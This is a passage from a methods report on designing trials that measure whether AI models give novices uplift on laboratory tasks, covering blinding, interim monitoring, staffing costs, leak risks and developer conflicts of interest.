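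| Laboratory space | Two daily sessions for eight weeks | Space reserved for 24 weeks, although the trial might need only eight |
| Staff contracts | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Up to 24 weeks, with a possible early end |
| Model access | Current models from three developers, without safety classifiers | A frozen version on the same terms for 24 weeks |
| Ethics approval | A review board approved the protocol and every amendment | Approval in advance for each planned change, and consent forms that explain early stopping |

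Blinding at Active Site depended on several precautions. The independent statistician loaded the allocation table directly into the study database, where staff could not see it. Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym for everything else. Among the study staff, only the two couriers who collected samples knew which arm each participant was in.

An interim analysis could fit into this system with little change. The couriers and assessors would work as before, and the independent statistician would combine the scores with the allocation table and send a report to the committee. The investigators would learn only whether to start the next cohort. The main problem is delay, because samples from both arms have to wait until there are enough to fill a mixed batch. The team could schedule a final mixed batch for the end of each cohort.

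The existing boards were not suited to the monitoring. The three-person committee had to stay blind to judge attendance fairly. The advisory board included a representative from each of two funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the study's design or implementation, and nothing suggests that their presence on the board affected the trial. But a board with a link to developers should not see early evidence about their models. A monitoring committee would need members with no such link, including a statistician and someone who knows the laboratory tasks well enough to recognise when one is too hard.

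The team would also have to make more of its decisions before the first look. Hong and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the trial had begun, which was acceptable because nobody had yet compared the arms. In a cohort trial, the committee would have compared them in week 8. A later change, such as the lower threshold for virus production, would have altered results that the committee had already used to decide whether to continue.

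### Evidence on staffing costs

The best figures on the cost of adaptive designs come from medicine. *Costs and staffing resource requirements for adaptive clinical trials* (Wilson, Biggs and colleagues, 2021) reports on the Costing Adaptive Trials project, in which seven British clinical trials units were asked to cost five hypothetical trials based on real ones. For each trial, a unit estimated the staff time and other costs of an adaptive and a non-adaptive version. The researchers then interviewed 10 of the staff who had made the estimates.

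The table gives the median increase for three of the five designs, with the range across units in brackets.

| Adaptive design | All staff time | Statisticians' time | Non-staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-sequential, one look for futility | 3.9% (2.7–27.7%) | 9.4% (2.3–34.2%) | 0.8% (0–6.3%) |
| Several arms with two looks | 3.0% (1.3–7.9%) | 16.7% (4.7–26.0%) | 0.8% (0–5.3%) |
| Sample-size re-estimation | 26.5% (0.8–38.9%) | 36.8% (2.9–56.3%) | 13.5% (0.8–19.0%) |

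The other two designs, one for dose-finding and one for a trial in two groups of patients, had median increases in staff time of 2.2% and 3.0%. Sample-size re-estimation had a much larger increase because it could lengthen the trial. When a trial's length could vary, every interviewee budgeted for the longest version, because units wanted to avoid asking the funder for more money later.

These are estimates for hypothetical trials. Wilson and colleagues invited 53 units, and the seven that took part were self-selected. Five of those seven had researchers involved in the project's grant application. The estimates also leave out costs outside the trials units, such as supplying the treatment. In an uplift study, the equivalent cost would be access to a frozen model.

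Statisticians' work increases the most, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to uplift studies. One interviewee allowed two more weeks for design, two more for the analysis plan and four for the interim analysis. Some interviewees also said that an adaptive trial needs a second statistician so that one can remain blinded.

The 2–4% figure probably doesn't apply to uplift studies. Those eight extra weeks of staff time would add about 4% to a trial that uses four staff-years in total, but about 15% to one that uses a single staff-year. The project's follow-up paper, *Practical guidance for planning resources required to support publicly-funded adaptive clinical trials*, links the variation between units to factors such as core funding and in-house computer systems, which a new uplift laboratory may lack. Splitting a single batch into cohorts also makes the trial up to three times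 as long, and in that respect it is more like sample-size re-estimation than the cheaper designs.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the extra cost compares well with the benefits, because even a two-stage design can reduce the average sample size by up to 35%. They add that measuring the outcome late lowers this maximum. A trial of short tasks could get much of the benefit at a small extra cost, but the committee and the statistician would add to the cost of a single-batch trial without reducing enrolment.

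### If interim results leak

If participants hear that models are helping, controls might leave, make less effort or use AI at home, and people with models might trust them too readily. Even without a leak, Active Site's controls came to believe significantly more strongly between weeks 2 and 8 that models would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced that the models were helping.

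If 20% of controls and 40% of people with a model would normally succeed, a leak that leads 15% of later controls to use the model secretly, with the same benefit, raises the success rate among later controls to 23%. Measured uplift among later participants then falls from 20 points to 17. A rumour that the model is useless could lower the success rate in the model arm, because participants there might stop consulting it.

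Cohorts also let information about the tasks spread. Hong and colleagues recruited around Boston, partly through advertisements at local universities. In a cohort trial, someone who finished in August could tell a friend starting in September which materials worked. This would raise success in both arms and could hide the benefit of a model that gives the same advice. Comparisons within each cohort would still be fair, but later cohorts would no longer be true novices. Confidentiality agreements and changes to the task details between cohorts would help.

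Even without a leak, the decision to continue reveals something about the interim results. If the protocol says the trial will stop whenever the arm with models is behind, everyone who has read it will know from the start of a second cohort that this arm is level or ahead. A non-binding futility rule reveals less, because the committee may continue for other reasons. The team could also keep the exact boundaries in a sealed part of the protocol until the trial ends.

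A developer that sees interim results could release a successor early so that a damaging finding appears to concern an old product, or cite a weak early result as evidence that its safeguards are sufficient. An outside laboratory should therefore withhold interim results by arm from the developer, even if the developer supplies the model. A developer that tests its own models needs the same barrier inside the company.

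A medical monitoring committee protects the patients in the trial, but in a misuse study most of the people at risk from a dangerous model are outside the trial. If early results show substantial uplift, waiting another 16 weeks to tell the developer could leave the model available without adequate safeguards. The monitoring committee's written rules could set a level of uplift at which it will tell the developer and the relevant government body in confidence, for example when the lower confidence limit is above the margin chosen before the trial. The protocol would treat that disclosure as the end of the main comparison, since the developer might then change or withdraw the model.

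Publishing an early result needs more care because the tested model may still be widely available, and people with harmful intentions could learn from the result which model to use. Active Site's advisory board assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised the paper. A sequential trial would need the same review at short notice.

### Four designs compared

The next table uses the examples from this section and, for the platform, the laboratory with 153 places from the previous section. Calendar time runs until the last outcome, so it excludes analysis and publication, which took Active Site another 26 weeks.

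| Design | Calendar time | Participants | Staffing | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed short trial, two-day task | About 15 weeks at 10 people a week, or days if everyone starts together | 150 | A small team, with no monitoring committee | Does this model help with one short part of the work? |
| Single long batch | 8 weeks | 153 | A full laboratory team for 8 weeks, with no monitoring committee | Did the models available at the time help novices complete the whole task? |
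| Successive cohorts with interim looks | 8 to 24 weeks, averaging 19 if the planned uplift is real | 51 to 153, averaging 119 if the planned uplift is real | A smaller laboratory team for up to 24 weeks, plus a committee and an unblinded statistician | Does one frozen model help novices complete the whole task, and is the evidence clear enough to stop early? |
| Platform | 17 to 26 weeks for each model, with no fixed end | 115 to 172 for each model, including its share of controls | Permanent laboratory staff, committee and statisticians | How much does each successive model help, compared with controls from the same period? |
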